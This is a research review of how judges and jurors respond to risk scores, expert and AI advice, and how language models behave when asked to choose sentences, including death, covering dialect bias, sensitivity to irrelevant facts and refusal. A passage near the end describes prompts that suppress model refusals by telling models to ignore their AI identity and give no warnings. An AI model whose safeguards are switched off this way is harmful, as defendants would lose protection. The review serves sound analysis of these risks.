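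The evidence against automation bias is even weaker, because most of these studies were not designed to detect it. The clearest test is how judges respond to wrong advice. Albright cites one field study that comes close to this test. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found cases in which someone had miscalculated the guidelines' recommended sentence. The mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed, so at least some judges had relied on a wrong number that they could have checked.

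### Would judges rely on a score more in a capital case?

There are good reasons to expect judges to rely less on risk scores in capital cases than in ordinary ones. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. In most capital cases the judge hears far more evidence, and the defence can challenge the score. The judge will also know many things that a checklist omits. If judges set risk aside for young thieves because of how much blame the thieves deserved, judges have more reason to do so when the main question is whether someone deserves to die.

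An experiment in college admissions also suggests that experts with plenty of other information may pay little attention to a score. Lee and colleagues built two similarly accurate models that rated applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they showed staff the rating from one model, chosen at random. The two ratings differed for more than 70% of applicants, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when staff saw the higher one. However, the ratings came without any recommendation, and newspapers are unlikely to report an admissions officer's mistaken rejection.

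Fear of public anger over a lenient sentence is the best reason to expect judges to rely more on risk scores in capital cases. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many Virginia judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can point to a low score if someone given a lenient sentence reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac think this may be why sentences for rape fell. They mention Aaron Persky, a California judge who gave a student six months in jail for sexual assault in 2016 and lost his job when voters recalled him. Murder attracts at least as much public anger as rape, so a judge who wants to spare a murderer from execution may value a low score even more.

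The same fear could make judges less willing to reject a high score, as it seems to have done for bail judges facing re-election. Some judges may also want to share the responsibility for an execution, whether or not anyone else would blame them.

Judges' experience with the software is less likely to weaken its influence in capital cases than in ordinary ones. In Virginia, the software's influence was strongest when judges first used it. Those judges sentenced drug and property offenders regularly and had years to form an opinion of it. A judge who hears one capital case every few years may be using the software for the first time.

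These arguments probably apply to different cases. When the evidence points clearly to life or death, a score should matter little after a long hearing. When the judge is still undecided after hearing everything, the high stakes make a second opinion more attractive. If a recommendation changed the outcome in such cases by 6 percentage points, as it did near the cut-off in Virginia, it would decide whether six in every hundred defendants were sentenced to life or death.

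## Controlled experiments: people advised by experts or machines

Whether a second opinion helps an undecided judge depends on how well the judge can tell good advice from bad. This is hard to test in real courts, because nobody knows for certain what the right sentence was. Deliberately giving wrong advice in a real case could also endanger a defendant's life. Experimenters therefore invent cases with a clear answer, give volunteers wrong advice and count how many follow it.

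### A doctor's opinion or a formula

The experiments closest to death-penalty sentencing concern the question Texas juries must answer about future violence. In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making* (2001), Krauss and Sales found that an expert's clinical opinion influenced mock jurors, volunteers acting as jurors, more than an actuarial forecast did. The preference persisted after adversary procedures, such as cross-examination, in which the other side attacks the expert's evidence. Courts, including the Supreme Court in *Barefoot*, had assumed that jurors could tell better evidence from worse. Krauss and Lee found the same preference for clinical testimony in 2003.

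The jurors gave the formula too little weight. A risk score is also actuarial evidence, so these results are nearly the opposite of automation bias. In a capital trial, underweighting such evidence could lead to more executions, because group statistics on prison violence usually favour the defence.

A later experiment, reported in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony* (Krauss, Lieberman and Olson, 2004), used the same case materials as the earlier studies but led its 163 mock jurors to think either analytically or intuitively. The analytical jurors gave more weight to the actuarial testimony when they judged how dangerous the defendant was, while the intuitive jurors were more influenced by the clinical testimony.

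Careful thought made jurors rely more on a formula here, although people often recommend it as a cure for automation bias. This greater reliance is an improvement if the formula predicts better than the doctor. But careful thought doesn't protect against a clerk entering the wrong criminal record, because a juror who reasons carefully from a wrong score will still reach a wrong answer.

The preference for clinical testimony may not be very robust. Cox (2014), in *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*, gave students and other eligible jurors a short case based on a real Texas trial. One side's expert relied on clinical opinion and the other's on statistics. Which side used which method made no significant difference to how dangerous the jurors thought the defendant was, or to whether they chose death. Clinical testimony did make the defendant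 seem more psychopathic. Having an expert on each side may explain why the sentence didn't change, although adversary procedures had not removed the preference in Krauss and Sales's study.

### What jurors in real capital trials remembered

Interviews with people who served on capital juries are not experiments, but they are a useful check on the mock trials. Montgomery, Ciccone and colleagues (2005), in *Expert Testimony in Capital Sentencing*, used interviews with 214 jurors from 65 South Carolina trials, 30 of which ended in a death sentence. The jurors rated how well certain descriptions fitted the defendant, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very well). These are the average ratings:

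| Description of the defendant | State called a psychiatrist or psychologist | Defence called one | Neither side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to other people | 3.40 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Went crazy when he committed the crime | 2.63 | 2.58 | 1.73 |
| Emotionally unstable or disturbed | 2.61 | 2.67 | 1.88 |

The first two columns overlap, because most jurors who heard one side's expert also heard the other's. After adjusting for facts such as the defendant's criminal record and the viciousness of the crime, Montgomery and colleagues found no significant link between testimony from the state's expert and jurors believing the defendant was dangerous. They did find a clear link between testimony from the defence's expert and jurors believing the defendant was mentally disturbed.

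Justice Blackmun had feared that jurors would accept psychiatrists' forecasts of violence uncritically. Montgomery and colleagues think their results contradict this, but their evidence has two weaknesses. Only eight jurors reported hearing a state expert but no defence expert, so the data provide little information about how a state expert alone influences jurors. The interviews also did not record what the experts talked about, and some state experts may have testified only to dispute the defence's claim of mental illness.

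Even jurors who reported no expert from either side gave an average danger rating of 3.23 out of 4. Jurors who have just convicted someone of murder probably already believe the person is dangerous, so a psychiatrist or a risk score that agrees with them may add little. A surprising score could do more to change their minds, for example by showing that few murderers seriously injure anyone in prison.

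Of the 25 jurors who had heard expert evidence on future danger and rated its importance, 21 called it unimportant or only somewhat important. This fits the other results, but people often don't know what influenced them. The study did not test whether believing the defendant was mentally disturbed made jurors less likely to vote for death, and some may treat disturbance as a reason for a death sentence.

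The interviews don't necessarily conflict with the early mock trials. Krauss and Sales compared one kind of expert with another, while Montgomery and colleagues compared having an expert with having none. Jurors could find a confident doctor more persuasive than a formula, even if neither adds much to what they have already learned about the crime.

### A judge against an AI

In Japan, citizens and professional judges choose sentences together, so a citizen might one day hear advice from both a judge and a program. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, that tested whom people would follow if the judge and the program disagreed.

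Each participant read about a murder. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband in his sleep, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. Half the participants read that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, which would keep the defendant out of prison. The other half read the reverse. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

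Watamura and colleagues found no significant preference for either adviser, though they had expected people to side with the judge when the defendant deserved sympathy. The facts of the case affected answers far more than the adviser did. In the first experiment, answers averaged 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other wife. In the second, they averaged 3.64 for the son whose mother wanted to die and 5.98 for the son who resented his mother.

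A non-significant result does not rule out a real difference, so Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to see how large a difference could be ruled out. In the first experiment, changing who recommended prison moved the average answer by 0.04 points, and Xie could rule out anything larger than a small effect. In the second, participants leaned towards the AI's side by 0.24 points, which could easily be chance, but Xie could not rule out a slightly larger preference for the AI.

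These results do not show whether advice influences people at all, because the experiments had no group without advice. A participant could start at 5, move up one point because the judge recommends prison, and move down one point because the AI does not, ending at 5 just like someone who ignores both. In a real court, the program may be the only adviser, or it may agree with the prosecutor, and then nothing would cancel its influence.

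Japan has the death penalty, but participants could choose only between prison and a suspended sentence, so the cases came from the lenient end of murder sentencing. The AI was only a label on a recommendation, with no explanation or score. More than half of the participants failed a simple check on whether they had read the case. The figures above exclude them, but there was no significant preference with them included either.

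An earlier Japanese experiment used a more serious crime, a killing during a robbery. According to Watamura and colleagues' summary, participants gave weight to sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but deferred more to the humans when the request was for a heavier sentence and the decision was more important. If the same holds for death sentences, fewer people would switch to death on a program's recommendation than on a human expert's, and studies of human advice would overstate the program's effect.

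### When the machine is wrong

The clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from a Spanish study about guilt rather than punishment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing the same way. A supposed AI rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants gave their own answer (high, medium or low) before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest answered afterwards.

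In the third case, 66% of those who answered before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who answered after seeing it. But when people had the chance to confirm or change the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 kept it. Of the rest, 58 changed it to the right answer and 67 chose "medium".

Among participants who had already judged the case themselves, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43% once they saw the AI's wrong rating. Many of the 83% who did not confirm the AI's mistakes had still moved away from the right answer, so a court that counted only confirmations would underestimate the AI's influence.

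In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the advice was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 before seeing the rating and 71 after. The advice therefore shifted judgments by about the same amount in both directions.

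A pull of ten points would change the sentence in few clear cases but could decide close ones. Suppose judges impose death whenever they rate the case for it above 50 out of 100. A judge whose rating rises from 18 to 28 still chooses a life sentence, but one whose rating rises from 45 to 55 now chooses death. Agudo and colleagues deliberately used easy cases, so the pull may be larger when the evidence is mixed. Chinese judges have something like a "medium" answer, the suspended death sentence. A judge who doubts a recommendation to execute might choose it even if the case called for a prison term.

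### Is this automation bias?

Most participants in the Spanish study do not seem to have accepted the machine's output unchecked. Those who answered "medium" had apparently noticed that the AI contradicted the witnesses, and they compromised. Agudo and colleagues suggest that anchoring explains the answers of people who saw the rating first.

Anchoring can affect sentencing even without a machine or any advice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a well-known experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence. The number on the dice affected the sentence, although everyone could see it was irrelevant to the case.

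Even a legal threshold can act as an anchor. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much to award an injured person. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion. The same review reports that sentences tend to follow the prosecutor's demand. A court that removed its sentencing software would therefore still have an anchor in the prosecutor's demand, and perhaps a harsher one.

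Anchoring cannot fully explain why people changed answers they had already given. They may have treated the AI as a second opinion. That can be reasonable, since the AI had been right in both earlier cases and nobody had told them how accurate it was. A judge who gives some weight to a usually reliable adviser will sometimes adopt its mistakes without being biased.

An experiment needs a more specific comparison to show automation bias. It could record whether people open fewer documents when software has already given an answer. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes this loss of independent checking as a typical effect of automated aids. Alternatively, the experiment could give two groups the same wrong recommendation, labelled as a machine's for one group and a person's for the other. The Japanese experiments did something similar, without telling participants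 which recommendation was wrong, and the label made no clear difference. None of these sentencing experiments recorded what people checked.

Researchers also define automation bias in different ways. Raji and Liu define it as a judge's chance of following a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. By that definition, a judge who learns to follow a reliable program only when it is right could show more automation bias than one who ignores it.

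### How often people follow

Participants in the Spanish study did not always confirm the wrong rating, and other laboratory studies also found limited obedience to machines. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could change their answer. They changed it in 7% of cases.

That figure probably understates how persuasive the advice was, because people had no reason to change an answer the program agreed with. If, hypothetically, they initially disagreed with it in 35% of cases, changing 7% of all answers would mean they gave way in one disagreement out of five. Agudo and colleagues think the program may have had less influence because participants knew it was right only 68% of the time and because they had committed to an answer before seeing its prediction.

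Officials seem to follow software much more closely than volunteers in experiments do. In Catalonia, Spain, prison staff use a program called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that staff disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The high rate of agreement is weak evidence that staff defer to the program, and the 18% may partly reflect how rare reoffending is. Still, staff who process many prisoners and must justify disagreeing with the program have more reason to agree with it than volunteers do.

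People may also follow advice selectively. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants were more willing to accept a high-risk prediction for a black defendant and a low-risk prediction for a white one. A program used in capital cases could be equally accurate for both groups and still lead to more death sentences for black defendants if judges followed its harsh advice more often for them.

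Judges have shown a similar pattern with rich and poor defendants. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* reports an experiment with 340 judges experienced in criminal sentencing. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case, as *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* explains. The defendant was either relatively poor or affluent, and the file came with or without risk assessment information. The information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

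The judges used the information, but obedience cannot explain why the same information had opposite effects. Perhaps it drew their attention to risk, and they then saw poverty as a sign of danger. Most people facing a death sentence are poor, so a similar effect in capital cases would mostly make death sentences more likely. However, a drug case is very different from a murder trial, and each judge gave only one sentence.

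### Why the public may not notice a rubber stamp

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that public distrust would expose judges who approved a program's recommendations without reading the file. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

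People considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding human review removed the gap, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a talk on the research, reports that the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about as fair as purely human ones.

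If the public considers a ten-minute check of a program's recommendation of death as fair as a two-day check, a judge loses no respect by doing the shorter one, and the court has little reason to pay for the longer one. Participants in the experiments knew how much the judge had done, but people outside an experiment usually see only a signed judgment. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a token human check can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

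Human review closed the whole gap among white and conservative participants, but only part of it among black liberals. A poll of the whole population could therefore show general satisfaction with a court's software even if a group with reason to worry about it remained doubtful.

Public trust matters less where someone else has a motive to check the judge's work. A defence lawyer in a capital case will look for signs that the judge did not read the file. To do this, the lawyer needs access to the software's recommendation, and Shanghai's defence lawyers do not have it. The experiments also measured how fair a procedure seemed to people who had nothing to lose by it. A defendant or a victim's family might care much more about ten minutes of review.

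### From short cases to a real trial

Low stakes could distort these experiments in either direction. Volunteers who earn a few shopping points may read carelessly and rely on the advice more than a judge would. They may also resist a machine's advice more than a judge would, because ignoring it can't hurt their careers. The Virginia judges who feared blame for releasing a dangerous person had a motive to follow a score, and online participants don't have that motive.

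Most participants were also not lawyers. Agudo and colleagues justify this by citing research in which laypeople and professionals responded to algorithms in much the same way. This similarity may hold for quick judgments from a page of facts, but is less likely to for a judge who knows the law on mitigating evidence and has heard the witnesses over several weeks. Legal training does not remove anchoring, as the dice experiment showed, but it may help a judge see that a program has left something out.

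Short written cases also make errors easier to find. In the Spanish study, the witness statements that contradicted the AI were on the same screen as the case. In a capital file, the fact that contradicts the program might be in one school report among thousands of pages. The share of judges who would miss a similar mistake in a real file could therefore be far higher than the 17% who accepted the wrong rating in the study.

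A more realistic test would give experienced judges the complete files of closed capital cases and plant a few errors in the program's advice. It would record which documents they opened and which sentence they chose, and include a group who received no advice. It would also need to let them deliberate, because capital courts in Japan, China and most American states decide in groups, while most participants in these experiments decided alone. One member who has read the whole file may correct the others, but discussion can also strengthen a first impression. In Cox's study, some jurors who had heard an expert's clinical opinion that the defendant was a psychopath thought him more psychopathic after discussing the case.

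## Tests of language models asked to choose a sentence

Tests of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write more of it, measure the advice a judge might receive. Experiments with volunteers and judges hold the advice fixed and measure how people respond to it. In the formula for switching, the language model tests can help estimate how often software would recommend death where the judge would choose life, or life where the judge would choose death. They cannot show how often judges would switch, because no judge takes part in them.

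### Life or death after a single tweet

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, reported in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, to see whether language models judge people by their dialect. African American English has its own grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in this dialect, each paired with a translation into Standard American English, and unpaired tweets in both dialects.

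Researchers told each model that someone had committed first-degree murder, quoted a tweet as that person's words, and measured whether the model favoured "life" or "death" as the sentence. The tweets had nothing to do with a crime, and the prompt never mentioned race. The models chose death for 27.7% of the tweets in African American English and 22.8% of those in Standard American English. In a separate test about an unspecified crime, the conviction rates were 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English.

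| Model | Death, African American English | Death, Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The study covered 12 versions of these five models, and the versions differed more than the table shows. The share of death sentences for African American English ranged from 4.1% in the largest T5 to 57.2% in the second-largest GPT-2. The "base" versions of RoBERTa and T5 chose death more often for Standard American English, and two other versions showed no clear difference. Hofmann and colleagues point out that smaller models generally showed less dialect prejudice, but the smallest GPT-2 had one of the widest gaps (49.3% against 35.6%), so size does not fully explain the differences.

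Hofmann and colleagues ran the prompt with the pronouns "he", "she" and "they", and the results for dialect were consistent across all three. But the models tended to choose death more often for "she", whatever the dialect. Nearly everyone on America's death rows is a man, so the models were not simply copying what courts do.

Some of the gap probably came from what people wrote about, not only how they wrote it. The death-sentence rates were 27.3% and 24.3% when the two tweets had the same meaning, and 28.4% and 19.9% when the tweets were unpaired.

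These percentages show whether dialect pushes a model towards life or death, not how often a judge would see the model recommend death. Hofmann and colleagues first measured how likely each model was to say "life" or "death" with no tweet, then counted whichever word the tweet had made relatively more likely. If a model starts at 80% for life and 20% for death, and a tweet moves it to 78% and 22%, the study counts that as a death sentence, although the model still strongly favours life.

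Even a small effect of dialect could matter in court. A program that isn't told a defendant's race may still be given a police interview or a letter to the judge, and its response to the dialect could add to the racial patterns in past death sentences. In a real case, the program would also be given hundreds of pages of evidence, which might outweigh the effect of dialect, but it might also be given far more of the defendant's own words than one tweet.

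When Hofmann and colleagues named black people in the prompt, the words GPT-4 most associated with them included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but for speakers of African American English they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Asking a model directly about black people would therefore not reveal its bias against speakers of the dialect. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved models' statements about race without changing their associations with dialect. This pattern may not hold for every model, since *Aligning to What?* (2025) found unfavourable associations in all the models it tested even when the prompt named black people.

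### Has anyone repeated the test?

These models are now old, and no court would choose any of them today. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 date from about 2019, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and the tested version of GPT-4 from 2023. Researchers have since looked for dialect bias in other settings, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2025 or 2026 choosing between a life sentence and a death sentence.

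The closest replications suggest that the underlying bias persists. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 answers from 19 models asked to label short texts with the same content in both dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adapted the method to housing decisions and to four varieties of English.

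Of these studies, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is the most relevant to capital appeals. Models rated pairs of tweets either separately or side by side, and they showed more dialect bias when they saw the tweets side by side. A program used for proportionality review would compare defendants the same way.

### Chinese cases with one detail changed

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used real cases to test whether models react to facts that should not matter. They started from 1,100 Chinese judgments and made 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which Chinese law makes the detail relevant. Then 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, chose a sentence for each version.

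Changing an irrelevant detail often changed the sentence a model chose. At the lowest randomness setting, the sentence changed in 7.5% of cases for the steadiest model, about 17% for the middle one and 59% for the least steady. With more randomness, the rates ranged from 28% to 84%.

Some of these changes are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether each detail consistently pushed sentences in one direction. In 14 of the 15 models they tested at the lowest setting, more details had a consistent effect than chance would explain.

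The direction of the bias could depend on the version of the model. In otherwise identical cases, the larger version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, gave women sentences about 4% shorter than men's, while the smaller version gave women sentences about 11% longer. A court that switched versions to save money could reverse the bias without noticing.

Neither newer nor larger models were fairer. The models whose sentences came closest to those of real judges tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the judges' biases. A designer who tests a program only by how well it predicts past sentences might therefore pick a more biased one. Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

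The models' sentences also missed the real ones by about 65 months on average, or 219%. A sentence cannot be more than 100% too short, so an average that high means that many were far too long. But a short real sentence inflates the percentage. A model that gives two years instead of six months is off by 300%.

The prompt included an instruction to treat any sentencing factor the case did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, as absent. This makes the task clear for an experiment, but it would be dangerous in a capital case, because a court program with the same rule would treat an incomplete file as proof that there was nothing to say for the defendant.

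The models could choose death, but the main analysis measured only the length of fixed prison terms. It therefore provides little evidence about how irrelevant details affect death sentences.

Newer tests can also hide mistakes about death sentences by scoring opposite errors the same. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had models write the reasoning and decision for 3,462 Chinese cases, 1,022 of them criminal. A model that recommends eight years when the real sentence was ten scores 0.8 out of 1. Life imprisonment and death need an exact match, so a model scores 0 whether it recommends death for someone who received life or life for someone who received death.

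All these scores go into a single average. If ten of the criminal cases ended in death or life imprisonment, a model could get all ten wrong and its average would fall by only about one percentage point. The scoring categories also do not separate immediate execution from a suspended death sentence, although in China that difference usually decides whether the prisoner dies.

### Experts, victims and defendants who speak

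Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models from 2025 a case in which an expert testified that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, and asked them to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Only the expert's university changed between versions of the case. The table gives each model's average over ten valid answers.

| Model | Expert from Ohio State | Expert from Yale |
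|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no valid answer | no valid answer |

Liu compares these gaps with a 1.5-point gap in research on people and concludes that prestige influenced the models less than it influenced people. The comparison is hard to interpret because a more convincing expert on fitness for trial should, if anything, make a death sentence more likely, but the ratings moved in the opposite direction.

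The variation between answers is more worrying than the gaps. Liu reports that ratings varied within models, from 3 to 9. A judge who asked once might see either number and could not tell that the next answer might be very different.

Liu also tested whether models rate a person's character higher simply because someone has harmed that person. In one story, a student lends her tablet to a classmate, who breaks it in one version. On a nine-point scale, people rate the student's character about 0.5 points higher when the tablet is broken, and the models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher. Every murder has a victim, so this effect might make a model harsher in murder cases, but Liu did not test whether the higher ratings led to longer sentences.

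Defendants can also affect the outcome by speaking. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play jurors with different backgrounds and political views. One of the 20, GPT-5.4, also wrote the 500 disputed criminal cases, and a lawyer checked them. The simulated jurors gave about 432,000 verdicts, some after reading a statement from the defendant and some without one.

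The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was harsher with the statement, though by less than 0.6 points on a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Some simulated jurors treated regret as an admission of guilt. That can make sense while guilt is in doubt, but a court considers a death sentence only after convicting the defendant, when remorse becomes a reason for mercy. Wu's jurors chose verdicts, so they might respond differently to the same words at a sentencing hearing.

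The role that the prompt assigned to the model also affected its answers. Simulated conservatives gave harsher verdicts than simulated liberals, and most models responded better to a statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. A company that instructs its program to answer as an "experienced, firm judge" may therefore make it harsher, and the judge who reads the advice may never see that instruction.

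### Closer to the average than the judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports the most favourable result for language models. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that, with suitable prompts, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

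Some of the difference in consistency comes from comparing one model asked many times with 123 different judges, rather than with one judge asked many times. The result does not contradict *LLMs on Trial*, because a model can vary less than a large group of judges and still change its answer when an irrelevant detail changes.

For prison terms, a model benefits from choosing a sentence close to the average. Suppose five judges would impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model always chooses 8. If the right sentence is 5 years, the judges miss it by 3.4 years on average and the model by 3. Whatever the right sentence is, the model will do at least as well as the judges do on average, because sentences that are too long and too short offset each other when averaged. An individual judge may still do better, as the judges who chose 4 and 6 years did here.

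This advantage is not guaranteed when the choice is between life and death. Suppose 60 of 100 judges would impose death in a case. There is no sentence halfway between the two, so a model that follows the majority recommends death every time. The model is then always right if death is the legally correct sentence and always wrong if life is, whereas 60% of the judges would be right in the first case and 40% in the second.

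### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an imaginary appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and of the law students in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

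Many lawyers would prefer GPT-4o's approach in that case. An appeal court is supposed to decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and being likeable doesn't give a defendant a better claim to win. Relying on sympathy can also be unfair, because judges may feel more of it for people like themselves.

Choosing a sentence in a capital case is different, because American law requires the court to be free to show mercy. A judge can lawfully decide that severe childhood abuse is reason enough not to execute a defendant, even if it does not excuse the murder and no precedent requires a life sentence. A model that gives such facts little weight would recommend death for some people whom a judge would have spared, and its reasoning might look more rigorous than the judge's.

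GPT-4o might handle mitigating evidence better than this suggests. The duty to consider such evidence comes from precedent, so a model that follows precedent closely might give the evidence serious weight once the prompt explains that duty. Posner and Saran's experiment did not involve choosing a sentence, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o would do so.

### Would a current model recommend death?

No published test appears to have measured whether the leading models of late 2026 refuse to recommend death, or lean towards a life sentence, when given a full capital case.

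In Liu's study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answer in up to 30 attempts at each version of the case, which is the nearest thing to evidence of refusal. But the model also failed to give a valid sentence in an embezzlement case, so it may have been refusing to sentence anyone. Liu left the other models' refusals out of their averages, so the averages do not show how often those models declined to answer.

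Asking models for their opinions about capital punishment is a poor substitute for asking them to choose a sentence. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash whether it is better to have the death penalty, and both leaned towards no in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. Many judges who oppose the death penalty have imposed it because they thought the law required it, and a model might do the same.

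Refusals also depend on the instructions a model is given. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that giving four small models a legal role made them 2 to 20 times as likely to refuse requests about criminal law, and that the effect varied between English, French and German. *LLMs on Trial* used a prompt that discouraged refusals by telling models to ignore their identity as an AI and give no warnings. A company selling sentencing software could do the same, so a model that refuses in its public version may not refuse in court.

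The pattern of refusals would matter as much as their number. A model that refuses in every capital case gives the judge no advice, but one that recommends life in some cases and refuses in the rest gives advice in only one direction, even if nobody designed it to. Judges who used such a model regularly might work out what its refusals meant, as judges in Virginia seem to have done with the empty box.

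## Safeguards: rules and procedures for a judge who may ignore the software

If one line in a prompt can stop a model from refusing, a defendant cannot rely on the model to refuse. Protection has to come from the law and court procedure. The US Supreme Court has set detailed constitutional rules on how a court may reach a death sentence, but it wrote them with juries, prosecutors and probation officers in mind. It does not appear to have ruled on a program's advice in a capital case, so how these rules apply to software has to be inferred.

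### Mitigating facts that a program leaves out

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death mandatory for first-degree murder. Under the main opinion, a court must consider the defendant's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing death.

*Lockett v. Ohio* followed two years later. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while another robber shot a pawnbroker. Ohio law restricted the judge to a short list of mitigating facts that did not include a minor role in the crime. The Court overturned her death sentence. Its main opinion held that whoever chooses the sentence must be free to consider anything about the defendant or the crime that the defence offers as a reason for mercy.

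A state that made its judges follow a program with a fixed list of inputs would almost certainly break this rule. If the program only advises, the judge can still weigh facts that it leaves out. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the Court overturned a death sentence because the trial judge believed the law barred considering a 16-year-old's violent upbringing. By analogy, a judge who wrote "the system gives childhood abuse no weight, so neither can I" would be making a legal error. But a judge who never opened the school reports because the program had not flagged them would leave nothing in the record for an appeal court to correct. The law guarantees that judges may consider mitigating evidence, but not that they will notice it or give it any particular weight.

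### Scores that the defence cannot see

A Florida judge sentenced Gardner to death in 1974, although the jury had recommended life. The judge relied partly on a background report, and Gardner's lawyer had not seen its confidential section. The Supreme Court vacated the sentence in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) describes the main opinion, which only three justices joined. Those justices concluded that a state may not base a death sentence even partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. They added that even if a court had a good reason to withhold something, the appeal court would still need the full report.

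A judge who used a secret risk score when imposing a death sentence would probably break this rule. Showing the defence only the score may not be enough, because a lawyer who sees "8 out of 10" can't explain it without knowing what went into it. Villasenor and Foggo imagine a defective program that raises the risk category of anyone whose crime took place in a postcode ending in 3. A defendant could check every fact in the file without finding the defect.

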